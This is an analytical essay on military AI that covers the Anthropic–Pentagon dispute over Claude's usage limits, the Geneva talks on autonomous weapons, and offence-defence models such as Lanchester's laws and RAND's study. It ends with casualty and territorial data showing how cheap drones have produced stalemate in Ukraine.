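The American armed forces buy their most advanced AI models from private companies, so a supplier can try to limit how its models are used. The Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude models in March 2025 under a special policy for government customers, and that September it asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to its court petition as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

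In January 2026, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put the term "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei three days to accept the term. Amodei refused on the 26th, and on 3 March Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude in the department's systems a "supply chain risk", according to the chronology in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The government had previously used that label mostly for companies linked to foreign adversaries.

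The Pentagon argued that once it has bought a tool, it must be free to use it for any lawful purpose, and that a private company shouldn't decide how the armed forces operate. Officials also feared that Anthropic could design Claude to refuse a task in the middle of an operation. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, later told CNBC that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. The restrictions he described are much broader than the two in the court documents.

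Anthropic considered both remaining uses unsafe. It argued that the government was punishing it for speaking publicly about AI safety, and that Congress had meant the law for hostile foreign actors, not domestic suppliers who disagree about contract terms.

Anthropic and the Pentagon each won in one court. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one of the Pentagon's two supply-risk designations of Anthropic as "illegal and baseless". She wrote that the Pentagon could choose any supplier but couldn't retaliate against a critic, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. She also found that Anthropic had no hidden access to models already running in national security systems.

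On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the court applied a different law, which covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product, while the law in the California case covers only the risk from an "adversary". The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

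The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own work and its contractors' work for it, while the rest of the government may still use Claude. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

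Anthropic's refusal has had little effect on how much AI the armed forces use. They kept using Claude in the bombing of Iran after the talks collapsed because it was already deeply embedded in their systems, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic by October and had begun deploying other advanced models adapted for military use. The Pentagon lost months of work in the dispute, and Anthropic lost a contract worth up to $200 million.

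A company's refusal would slow adoption more if its competitors also refused or had much worse models. Like states, suppliers can expect rivals to do what they refuse to do. The punishment of Anthropic may also discourage other companies from refusing, although investors still valued it at almost $2 trillion when it went public in November.

### The Geneva talks

Governments that want binding limits have mostly worked through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the 1980 treaty that includes the ban on blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. Its 2021 review conference ended without a mandate to negotiate, after opposition from Russia, the United States and other countries, according to Anews' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021).

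The next review conference met from 16 to 21 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on binding rules, and more than 100 states wanted new law. Russia led the opposition and used procedural objections to delay the conference from its first day. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report based on The Guardian's coverage, reports that American diplomats looked for a compromise but also resisted a binding treaty. The United States, Russia and Israel reject binding rules in principle, according to Head Topics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter*.

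Reports conflict on the European position. Antena 3 lists Britain, France and Germany among the countries that opposed a binding law, but also says that European states were willing to support a new protocol. According to Head Topics, the German foreign ministry said it was ready to negotiate a binding protocol that everyone could accept, and didn't rule out a weaker agreement. Germany and France favour banning weapons that are entirely beyond human control and regulating other weapons with autonomous functions.

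The conference can adopt a measure only if all 128 parties agree, so the least willing party limits how strong it can be. Some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate". The final mandate gives government experts two years to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus and leaves open whether it will be legally binding. The United States had wanted five years. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while campaigners complained of a "watered-down mandate", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

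The consensus rule had already affected the elements of a possible instrument that the experts agreed on in September. During those talks, American and Russian delegates removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike, according to *Росія не зняла заперечень*, an article from the Ukrainian outlet РБК-Україна. The requirement would have covered far more weapons than a ban on fully autonomous ones, including software that only recommends targets.

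Treaty supporters win easily in the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough. Anews reports that in October 2026, 163 states voted for a resolution calling for negotiations in the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament. The previous year's resolution on autonomous weapons received 156 votes there, with five states opposed, including the United States and Russia. But Assembly resolutions aren't binding, and voting for negotiations doesn't commit a state to accept the result. A government can also support a treaty at little risk when it expects others to block it.

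The majority of states that want a treaty on autonomous weapons could write one without the opponents, as states did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Diplomats warned in 2021 that such a treaty would do little good if only countries that make no autonomous weapons joined it. It might still discourage companies and allies from helping to build them. But states that have accepted a ban may abandon it when they feel endangered. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia.

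### Checking limits on software

A treaty would also need a way to verify that a person controls a weapon, but human-controlled and autonomous weapons may differ only in their software. Governments would resist letting inspectors read the code, because an enemy who knew how a drone recognises tanks could learn to fool it. Inspectors also couldn't be sure that the code they read was the version in use, or that nobody would replace it the next day.

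In 2013, the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed checking records of attacks instead. For each attack, the weapon would store the operator's command and what its sensors had detected beforehand. The armed force would keep this record secret but give an international body a cryptographic hash of it, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the record. If an attack later looked suspicious, inspectors could ask for the record, recalculate the hash and check that it matched the one they had been given.

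A match would prove that nobody had changed the record since the armed force handed over the code, but not that the record was accurate in the first place. A state could invent an operator's command or leave out an attack. Inspectors might catch some omissions by comparing the number of records with the number of strikes that satellites and witnesses had observed. A record of someone pressing a button also can't show that the person had time to think.

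Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth considered other possibilities in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), including limits on a weapon's physical characteristics or observable behaviour. States could, for example, restrict the range or explosive load of all uncrewed aircraft, whether a person or software controls them. Inspectors could check such limits much more easily. But armed forces would also have to give up remotely piloted aircraft that nobody was trying to ban, so they would be less likely to agree.

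Imperfect checks may still be enough if a state can respond quickly to cheating. A state that has already tested autonomous software might be able to install it on its existing drones within weeks of discovering a violation. The agreement would then prevent routine use of autonomous weapons but leave every party able to switch to them in a war.

### What public preference has changed

Voters' clearest way to slow adoption may be through the budget. In the US elections of November 2026, the Democrats won both houses of Congress, which put the Trump administration's plan for $1.5 trillion of defence spending in doubt. The plan included nearly $54 billion for the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. That money was in a separate bill, which analysts think will probably fail once the new Congress meets. One analyst said the Pentagon's drone programme might receive only a "fraction" of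 the money requested. But both parties are likely to keep supporting autonomous equipment, according to Banner and Backbone, so any cuts would come more from a dispute about total spending than from opposition to the weapons.

Public unease about autonomous killing has helped to keep human control on the diplomatic agenda and given governments a reason to promise it. It is harder to tell how much this unease has changed what armed forces do, because commanders have their own reasons to avoid weapons they can't predict. The United States, Russia and Israel have all adopted military AI while rejecting a binding treaty. People in the nine countries surveyed were broadly willing to accept most uses of military AI, so these governments didn't have to defy the public to adopt it for those uses.

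The claim that public preference makes no difference is therefore too strong, but there is little sign that public opposition has stopped a major power from adopting a use of AI it badly wanted. Opposition is most likely to matter for fully autonomous attacks that bring only a small military advantage. Horowitz's experiments suggest that much of it would weaken if a rival started winning battles with such attacks.

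## Whether AI favours attack or defence

If armed forces adopt most of the military AI they want, the result depends partly on whether it helps attackers or defenders more. Battlefield stalemate is more likely if it helps defenders more. Political scientists discuss this in terms of the offence-defence balance, which is the cost of a successful attack relative to that of a successful defence.

Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, express the balance as the ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory to the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an attacker needs $3 billion of forces to beat $1 billion of them, the ratio is 3:1. A higher ratio is better for the defender. Attacking seldom costs less than defending, so people who say that AI "favours attack" usually mean that it lowers the ratio, perhaps from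 3:1 to 2:1, not that it pushes the ratio below 1:1.

### Why the balance might matter

Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, explained in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) why easy attack is dangerous even among states that don't want to conquer anyone. Suppose two neighbours each have forces worth $10 billion. If an attacker needs three times the defender's forces to win, either state would need $30 billion to overrun the other, so neither has to worry about a small build-up. If an attacker needs only 1.2 times the defender's forces, $12 billion is enough. A state that spends another $2 billion on its own protection can then also invade, and its neighbour may arm in reply or attack while it still can.

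Jervis also counted the benefit of striking first as part of the balance between attack and defence. Glaser and Kaufmann treat it separately, which is useful for thinking about AI because drones that destroy aircraft on the ground increase the benefit of a surprise attack without making it easier to occupy a country.

Making attack easier doesn't always make things worse. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models mathematically how two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They are best off when defence has a large advantage, because a modest army can then deter the other side. When attack has a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be quick and small. The states are worst off in between, where they have to arm heavily to keep the peace and any wars are large. A technology that shifted the balance partway from defence to attack could therefore do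 more harm than one that shifted it all the way. But the model's measure of harm includes spending on arms as well as losses from war, so it is only a rough guide to the number of deaths.

Some scholars doubt that the balance between attack and defence is a useful idea. Keir Lieber, an American political scientist, argued that most weapons serve both purposes. Germany used tanks to overrun France in 1940, and the Soviet Union used them to contain German breakthroughs at Kursk in 1943. Stephen Biddle, another American scholar, argued in *Military Power* (2004) that how an army uses its forces matters more than its technology.

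The First World War offers evidence for both sides of this dispute. According to Scharre, in *Hyperwar*, defenders in Napoleon's time could fire about two shots at each soldier advancing over open ground, and by 1916 they could fire about 200. This firepower made attacking more dangerous. Yet in March 1918 the German army broke through the British trenches with much the same weapons, by using short bombardments and small groups of infantry that bypassed strongpoints. It advanced some 60 kilometres before it outran its supplies. Nobody can work out the effect of a new weapon from the weapon alone, and Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, asks whether there is a meaningful balance of technology, geography and human factors taken together.

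### Lanchester's square law

Much of the argument about cheap drones is about how many it takes to beat a smaller number of better ones. During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published a simple model of such fights. He assumed that every surviving unit can aim at any enemy and destroys enemies at a constant rate.

Let *A* and *B* be the numbers of units left on each side, and let *a* and *b* be the rates at which one unit on each side destroys enemy units. Then *A* falls at the rate *bB*, and *B* falls at the rate *aA*. The quantities *aA*² and *bB*² shrink at the same rate, 2*abAB*, so the difference between them stays constant. A side's strength is its units' effectiveness multiplied by the square of their number. The number is squared because a larger force has more weapons firing and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

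Suppose 100 drones meet 300 cheap enemy drones, and each of the 100 is four times as effective as each of the 300. The better drones have a strength of 4 × 100², or 40,000, and the cheap ones have 300², or 90,000. The cheap drones win with a remaining strength of 50,000, so about 224 of them survive, which is the square root of 50,000. The better drones would have to be nine times as effective to make up for being outnumbered three to one.

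The result also depends on all the drones fighting at once. If the 300 cheap drones arrived in three waves of 100, the better drones would defeat all three and finish with 50 left. An army that can concentrate its forces, or catch the enemy's while they are scattered, can gain more than it would from better equipment. Davies, in *Geek of the week*, expects success in future air campaigns to depend on numbers, persistence and technical quality, probably in that order.

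The square law fails when forces can't see individual targets and fire into an area instead. A larger force then gives the enemy more to hit, so strength is effectiveness multiplied by the number of units, not by its square. Under this linear law, the 100 better drones have a strength of 400 against the other side's 300, and they win with 25 left. The square law also fails when terrain or short range keeps many units out of the fight. It fits exploding drones poorly because each drone can destroy at most one target, whereas surviving units in Lanchester's model keep shooting.

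Real forces also retreat, run out of ammunition and receive reinforcements. The Dupuy Institute warns that combat models in general have a deeper problem, because researchers have little empirical knowledge of how combat works. Lanchester's law helps show why numbers can matter so much, but it can't forecast a particular battle.

Lanchester's square law, under which a force's strength grows with the square of its numbers, does not by itself favour attack or defence. Defenders can raise their effectiveness by shooting from cover. An old rule of thumb holds that an attacker needs three times as many troops as the defender at the point of attack. Under the square law, that would make each defender about nine times as effective as each attacker. Cheap drones could help a defender man its trenches or help an attacker reach the three-to-one ratio.

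### RAND's four competitions

In January, seven researchers at RAND, an American research organisation that often works for the Pentagon, published a study that applied Lanchester's law to AI. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette and colleagues, 2026) examined four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber attack against cyber defence. The researchers asked how war would change if AI removed the limits of human brainpower but not the limits on information, according to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable*. They also told American planners to assume that their enemies would be sophisticated and would adapt, as Homeland Security News Wire reports in an article with the same title as the study.

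The researchers expect AI to make quantity more valuable. Their historical example is Germany's Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, which in 1945 was roughly nine times as lethal as the American P-51 Mustang. Under the square law, slightly more than three Mustangs per jet would have been enough to win. The researchers think nine to one is probably about the largest advantage in quality anyone can have over a capable rival. In their hypothetical battle, 300 autonomous fighters with that advantage face 950 simpler drones. The fighters' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' is 950², or 902,500, so the drones win with about 304 left.

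In the past, a side that relied on numbers often had to spend more in total than its opponent. Robotic aircraft could change that, because they need no ejection seats, life support or pilot training, and an air force can store them for years like missiles. The RAND team estimated that a crewed Chinese J-20 would cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie. At that ratio, 950 drones would cost as much as 202 expensive fighters, which is about a third less than the cost of the 300 fighters the drones defeat. If the square law held, an expensive fighter would have to be 4.7², or about 22, times as effective as a cheap one to be worth its price.

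That calculation holds only if both kinds of aircraft can reach the same fight and find each other. Drones with too little range to get there contribute nothing, however many an air force buys. The limit of nine to one also depends heavily on one pair of aircraft from 1945. The researchers claim an advantage for quantity only in some uses and expect the most advanced systems to keep important roles.

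The RAND researchers think armies can hide well enough to keep up with better detection. They describe "fog of war machines", software that would direct decoys, send false radio traffic and move troops when no satellite is overhead. Many people instead expect armies to become much easier to see, because software can combine satellite images, radar and intercepted signals faster than human analysts can. Scharre expects AI to make hiding increasingly difficult, and camouflage and decoys more important.

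One limit on military AI is that no computer can analyse information its sensors never collected. If a satellite can't tell a real missile launcher from a good inflatable copy, faster software won't help. A weaker argument is that combining data from many sensors into a single picture is an NP-hard problem, which means that no known method can solve every case of it quickly. Good approximate answers may be enough, since delivery companies use them every day to plan routes, which is also an NP-hard problem.

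If AI helps forces find targets more than it helps them hide, the change could favour either attack or defence. On land, an attacker usually has to gather a large force before an offensive, so better detection helps the defender. But it also helps an attacker who wants to bomb air defence radars and bases, which are hard to move.

The RAND researchers expect armed forces to keep "mission command", in which senior officers set the objectives and local units decide how to achieve them. They don't expect AI to centralise command in a single machine or let every drone decide for itself, because headquarters and units at the front each know things the other doesn't. Mission command could help a defender whose communications have just been bombed, but also an attacker deep in enemy territory.

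The researchers see the clearest gain for defence in cyber conflict. Attackers have an advantage because they need to find only one flaw in the millions of lines of code that a defender has to protect. AI could reduce that advantage by helping programmers remove flaws before anyone uses the software. The researchers expect this benefit in the long term, but think attackers will always be able to get into some networks.

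Attackers can target the defender's AI. If they take over the software that guards a network, they may gain access to everything on it. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study for the British foreign ministry, warns that attacks on military AI could undermine strategic stability as armed forces rely on it more.

### When more investment helps attack first and defence later

Doubling the forces on both sides can change the balance between attack and defence, even though a ratio such as 3 to 1 stays the same. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) show why in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* In their model of an invasion, an attacker can strike at any of several points along a front. The defender doesn't know which points the attacker will choose, so it spreads its troops evenly. The attacker concentrates its troops at as few points as possible, but only a limited number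 of troops can usefully fight at each point.

The numbers below use the settings from Garfinkel and Dafoe's illustration, with soldiers added to make them concrete. There are ten points, at most 1,000 soldiers can fight at each, and every defender at a point stops two attackers.

| Soldiers on each side | Defenders at each point | Points the attacker can fill | Attackers who get through |
|---|---|---|---|
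| 1,000 | 100 | 1 | 800 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 2 | 1,200 |
| 3,000 | 300 | 3 | 1,200 |
| 4,000 | 400 | 4 | 800 |
| 5,000 | 500 | 5 | 0 |

When armies are small, the defender's line is thin everywhere, and extra troops let the attacker push a larger force through. As armies grow, the defender becomes strong everywhere and surprise stops helping the attacker. The share of attackers who get through falls from the start, from 80% to 60% and so on. Growth helps the attacker at first only because an invader needs a force of a certain size to achieve anything once it is through.

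Garfinkel and Dafoe give France's Maginot Line as an example. The fortifications did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany went round them in 1940. With twice the resources on both sides, France might have closed the gap.

They find the same pattern in the search for zero days, software flaws that the developers and users don't know about. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each side finds some at random. If both find 10, the defender will on average have found one of the attacker's 10, which leaves the attacker with 9 usable flaws. If both find 50, the attacker has 25. If both find 90, the attacker is back to 9, and at 100 has none. AI that speeds up the search for both sides could therefore help attackers for years before it helps defenders. The turning point would come sooner if both sides used similar tools that tended to find the same flaws. The model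 also assumes that no new flaws appear. If programmers kept adding them faster than anyone could find them, the turning point might never come.

Four conditions are together enough to produce this pattern: a point that the defender covers fully is safe, the defender can eventually cover every point, the attacker can exploit the gaps until then, and a successful attack at one point is worth something even if every other point holds.

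Missile defence probably fails the second condition. Suppose a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 70% chance of hitting. The chance that both miss is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. On average, 9 missiles get through in an attack of 100, and 90 get through in an attack of 1,000, even though the ship fires ten times as many interceptors at the larger attack. The defender can't solve this by firing many more interceptors at once, because they would get in each other's way. So if both sides keep adding missiles, the attacker benefits at every stage.

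Garfinkel and Dafoe think a defender might eventually fill the airspace around a target with drones, because defensive drones can hover, coordinate their movements and attack several enemies one after another. They consider this plausible but far from certain, and it assumes that defenders rely mainly on drones to stop attacking drones. They wrote in 2019, when swarm attacks were still speculative.

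### How defences become saturated

A defence can work well against a small attack and fail against a larger one. Suppose an air defence system can engage 100 drones in one attack and stops 90% of those it engages. Doubling the attack from 100 drones to 200 would raise the number that get through from 10 to 110.

| Drones in the attack | Drones the defence can engage | Drones stopped | Drones that get through |
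|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 45 | 5 |
| 200 | 100 | 90 | 110 |
| 200 | 200 | 180 | 20 |

Suppose a defence can engage at most 100 drones in one attack and stops 90% of those it engages. If 50 drones attack, 5 get through. If 200 attack, 110 get through, because the defence can't engage the second hundred. Four times as many drones therefore produce 22 times as many hits. Doubling the defence's capacity would cut the number that get through from 110 to 20, even with no improvement in accuracy.

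Once the defence is engaging as many drones as it can, every extra drone gets through, and each engagement the defender adds stops 0.9 of a drone on average. The outcome of a long contest therefore depends heavily on what each side pays. In an example with invented prices, a defender that fires a $1 million missile at every $30,000 drone will run out of money before the attacker does. If the defender uses guns or interceptor drones that cost $3,000 per engagement, the cost disadvantage shifts to the attacker. The $1 million missile may still be worth firing once to save a $300 million aircraft, but an enemy that knows this can keep sending drones until the missiles run out.

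Ammunition or time can limit a defence's capacity. A ship may carry a limited number of missiles, while a gun with plenty of shells may not have time to hit every drone if they arrive together. AI helps a defender most with the shortage of time, by tracking many targets and assigning weapons to them at once. It also helps an attacker coordinate hundreds of drones to arrive from different sides in the same minute.

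### Whether defence is inherently harder

Some people think attack will always have the advantage because a defender has to guard every direction all the time, while an attacker can choose one direction and one moment. They argue that if AI gives both sides more of everything, the attacker will use it better.

How many forces a defender needs depends on how quickly it can move them. If attackers could come from ten directions, a defender whose guns can't turn or move needs ten sets of guns, while a ship whose missiles can fly in any direction needs only one set. The number of separate targets matters more than the number of directions. A country with thousands of power stations has a much worse problem than the ship, because a missile battery near one station can't protect another 500 kilometres away.

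Attackers need weapons that can travel, as well as fuel and ammunition far from home. Kallenborn, in *Swords and Shields*, argues that autonomous defensive weapons may be cheaper than offensive ones because they can stay in one place and operate on a known battlefield. Early warning also reduces the value of surprise, and software that notices unusual movements could give defenders more warning. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's invasion model, the attacker gets through only because the defender can't tell where the attack will come. If the defender knew in time to move its troops, the attacker would lose much of its advantage. An aggressor also risks drawing other countries into the war against it.

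Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), three researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, make a more modern case for attack in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*. They focus on technical problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as breaking a code or finding a submarine. They estimate that a team of experts might spend $1 million on one unlikely idea for breaking a code, while AI could generate and test a thousand such ideas for a few hundred dollars. An enemy could then search an enormous number of possibilities for a single weakness in a country's defences.

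Defenders can run the same search, but they also have to fix the weaknesses they find. Los Alamos helps to design American nuclear warheads, and the three researchers say that even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. A company can often repair a web browser in days. Making weaknesses easier to find therefore threatens old, slow-changing weapons far more than it threatens software. Generous and colleagues did not know of any AI breakthrough that had undermined American military superiority, though they point out that another country would keep such a breakthrough secret.

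### Why the answer differs by domain

The balance on land depends on taking and holding ground. Cheap drones that find and hit vehicles make it dangerous to gather an invasion force, as both armies have found along Ukraine's front line. Automated weapons also tend to be more reliable for the defender. An army that stays in place can prepare the terrain, jam radio links and set out objects that confuse image-recognition software, while an invader has to operate in surroundings that may be new to its machines. The Uran-9, an uncrewed combat vehicle that Russia sent to Syria, struggled to spot enemies more than about two kilometres away and couldn't use its sensors or weapons while moving, according to Kallenborn. Better software could reduce the invader's disadvantage over time.

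An attacker that only wants to destroy a target with long-range strikes doesn't have to occupy it. In the 2026 war with Iran, the United States carried out more than 13,000 strikes and controlled the air, but Iran still fired over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region in 39 days. Scharre recounted in an August article that these attacks destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft, including a $300 million E-3 radar plane, and killed seven American service members. He thinks cheap drones and AI are narrowing the gap between the United States and weaker enemies. However, missiles destroyed the E-3, and the drones' contribution is unclear without figures for how many weapons the defences stopped.

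The same war is also evidence against the idea that AI makes attack decisive. Scharre judged that the United States had not achieved its aims, and Iran still controlled the Strait of Hormuz when he wrote. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, calls the campaign another failure of strategic air power, even with AI's help. Each side could hurt the other from a distance, but neither could win that way. AI might therefore make destruction easier while leaving conquest as hard as before. That would be more consistent with a long, deadly stalemate than with quick victory or peace.

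In cyberspace, the balance between attack and defence depends more on how fast people repair flaws than on distance. A single figure for that balance would hide differences between organisations. The same AI tools may make well-funded organisations that update their software every week safer, while making a power grid that runs on twenty-year-old controllers easier to attack.

The domains also affect each other. Hacking an air defence network can make a bombing raid easier, and destroying an enemy's drone factories from the air can make a ground offensive easier. Kallenborn points out that defensive weapons can also help an attacker by protecting invading forces from the defender's fire. Drones now make it very dangerous to advance, but they would matter much less, and ground invasions would be easier, if an army could surround its moving columns with interceptors that reliably shot them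 down.

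## What recent wars show about stalemate and its death toll

In Ukraine, cheap drones have made advancing so dangerous that neither army can take much ground. Russia invaded in February 2022, and the front has moved little since that November, so the war fits the definition of a battlefield stalemate. It has also killed hundreds of thousands of people.

### How many people the war in Ukraine has killed

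Neither government publishes full figures for its dead. The best evidence about Russian losses is a database of death records from Rosstat, Russia's state statistics agency, which two hacker groups gave to journalists in November 2026. Mediazona's *Leaked Rosstat data reveals 500,000 Russian war dead* (2026) counts at least 490,000 soldiers whose deaths Russian registry offices had recorded by the end of September. The journalists checked the records against their own list of named dead, the national inheritance register and court rulings, and concluded that the data was genuine. Rosstat denies that the hack succeeded.

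The true toll is higher, because families and officials sometimes register a death years late. Drones often prevent armies from recovering bodies, according to Kyiv Independent's *Russian war death toll likely near 700,000* (2026). Since 2023, Mediazona has documented more than 160,000 Russian soldiers reported missing and found that fewer than 10% later turned up alive. To account for unregistered deaths, Mediazona and another independent Russian outlet used actuarial methods, similar to how insurers estimate claims for accidents not yet reported, according to Meduza's *More than 700,000 Russian troops died in the war in Ukraine* (2026). They estimated a total of about 700,000 Russian dead. The journalists say the possible error is large and almost all of it comes from the last twelve months, according to Fakti.bg's *New Estimate Reveals Scale of Russian Losses* (2026).

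Other estimates of Russian deaths are mostly lower. *Russian Blood and Treasure* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, put them at 400,000 to 450,000 by June. Mediazona's estimate runs three months later, but that explains only part of the gap. CSIS thought Russia was losing at most 34,000 soldiers a month, killed and wounded together, so three more months would have added about 100,000 deaths even if all of those soldiers had died. CSIS probably undercounted the missing. Meduza's *Russia's military losses in Ukraine surpass any major power since WWII* (2026) had already criticised CSIS for not explaining how it reached its January estimates. The Economist's statistical model gives a range wide enough to include both the CSIS and Mediazona estimates, according to UA.News' *Russia's casualties in the war against Ukraine could reach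 2.1 million soldiers* (2026).

Ukrainian losses are even less certain. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in July that about 50,000 Ukrainian soldiers had died, fewer than the 55,000 he gave in February (Myronyshena, *Russian losses KIA 14 times higher than Ukraine's, Zelensky says*, 2026). His figure leaves out the missing and is almost certainly too low. UALosses, a project that collects the names of the dead, lists nearly 100,000 killed and almost as many missing (Радіо Свобода, *Зеленський стверджує, що сили РФ втратили вбитими приблизно 700 тисяч осіб*, 2026). The same article cites a BBC figure of 200,000.

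| Who died | Deaths | Counted up to | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian soldiers, registered deaths only | at least 490,000 | September 2026 | Mediazona |
| Russian soldiers, including unregistered deaths | about 700,000 | September 2026 | Mediazona |
| Russian soldiers | 374,000 to 770,000 | October 2026 | The Economist |
| Russian soldiers | 400,000 to 450,000 | June 2026 | CSIS |
| Ukrainian soldiers | 125,000 to 150,000 | June 2026 | CSIS |
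| Ukrainian soldiers, excluding the missing | about 50,000 | July 2026 | President Zelensky |
| Ukrainian soldiers | 200,000 | February 2026 | BBC |
| Civilians in Ukraine | 17,994 | October 2026 | United Nations |

The lowest figures for the three groups add up to about 440,000 deaths and the highest to about 990,000. Even the lowest total is more than four times the threshold for a mass-casualty conflict, and the highest is about a tenth of the threshold for a catastrophic one.

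Estimates of the wounded are rougher still. The Economist puts Russian casualties, killed and wounded, at between 1.4 and 2.1 million. Ukraine's General Staff claims 1,658,374, including 68,104 in November 2026, the worst month of the war, according to the Kyiv Independent's *'One regiment a day'* (2026). CSIS estimates Ukraine's killed, wounded and missing at 525,000 to 625,000.

The civilian figure comes from Interfax-Ukraine's *At least 372 civilians killed in Russian attacks on Ukraine in Oct* (2026), which also reports 57,854 wounded. UN monitors count only the cases they can verify, so they miss many deaths in places they cannot reach, such as Mariupol during the 2022 siege. Deadlock at the front has not protected people in the cities behind it. In the first ten months of 2026, at least 2,957 civilians died and 17,218 were injured, 63% more than in 2025, according to Interfax-Ukraine's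 *UN* (2026). Long-range missiles and drones caused more than half of October's civilian casualties, and short-range drones caused 19%.

### How little ground changes hands

Russian forces captured 2,034 square miles of Ukraine between February 2025 and February 2026, or about 440 square kilometres a month, according to Russia Matters' *The Russia-Ukraine War Report Card, Feb. 25, 2026* (2026). At that rate, Russia would need roughly ninety years to take the remaining four-fifths of the country. CSIS calculates that Russia then lost a net 400 square kilometres or so in April and May 2026. In October its net loss was only 27 square kilometres, according to Kyiv Independent's *Russia breaks yearly troop losses record in Ukraine at 432,519 casualties* (2026), although Ukraine's General Staff counted 54,400 Russian casualties that month.

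The defender's advantage has held back both the Russian and Ukrainian armies. CSIS measured the main Russian offensives at 50 to 90 metres a day and Ukraine's most successful counter-attack of early 2026 at about 90. In the first weeks of the invasion, forces had advanced 3,000 to more than 7,000 metres a day. The recent pace is close to that of the Battle of the Somme in 1916.

### How cheap drones stop an advance

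Drones interfere with every stage of a traditional breakthrough, in which an army gathers a large force opposite a weak point in a defended line, pushes it through quickly and sends supplies and reinforcements after it.

Small surveillance drones watch the roads, woods and villages behind the front all day, and at night they use thermal cameras. Ukrainian units share these sightings through Delta, software that maps friendly and enemy positions. A column of armoured vehicles is therefore likely to be spotted long before it reaches the front. Artillery, missiles or longer-range drones can hit it while it is still assembling.

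Attackers have to cross what soldiers call the kill zone, which CSIS puts at about 20 to 40 kilometres deep. Mines and ditches slow their vehicles or force them onto a few routes. Much of the remaining defence comes from first-person-view (FPV) drones, which pilots steer using an onboard camera and crash into a vehicle, a trench or a single soldier. Russian commanders have responded by sending as few as half a dozen soldiers forward at a time, on foot. Small groups are harder to see, but drone crews still find and hit many of them.

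A few soldiers may slip between the Ukrainian positions and occupy a cellar or a line of trees. Their food, ammunition and reinforcements must then cross the same zone, as must the vehicles to evacuate their wounded. Without this support, the group is too weak to go further and may not survive a counter-attack. This is why, according to CSIS, successful infiltration takes small pockets of ground without making the defensive line collapse.

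A return to heavier attacks does not seem to have solved the problem. Russian losses in the sector held by Ukraine's Azov Corps rose in November, which the corps attributed to a Russian shift towards armoured vehicles.

Euromaidan Press (2026) reports that Russia launched about 301,000 first-person-view (FPV) drones in June 2026 and that Ukraine launched 50% more, or about 450,000. At that rate, Ukraine would use 5.4 million a year, compared with the roughly 4.5 million its defence ministry had planned to buy in 2025. Euromaidan Press also estimates 39,300 Russian casualties that June, so Ukraine launched at least eleven FPV drones for each Russian casualty. Many drones attack vehicles or buildings, and many fail to reach their targets. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research organisation, reported in early 2025 that 60% to 80% of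 Ukrainian FPV drones failed in this way.

CSIS cites estimates that drones cause over 90% of Russian casualties. Journalists at the Russian outlet Important Stories examined leaked death records and found that explosions or shrapnel caused 177,009 of 194,885 combat deaths, or 91%, according to UA.News' *Russian military casualties as of November 25* (2026). This is consistent with the estimates but can't confirm them, because the explosions and shrapnel came from shells and mines as well as drones. The records also show that few of these soldiers died from bullets.

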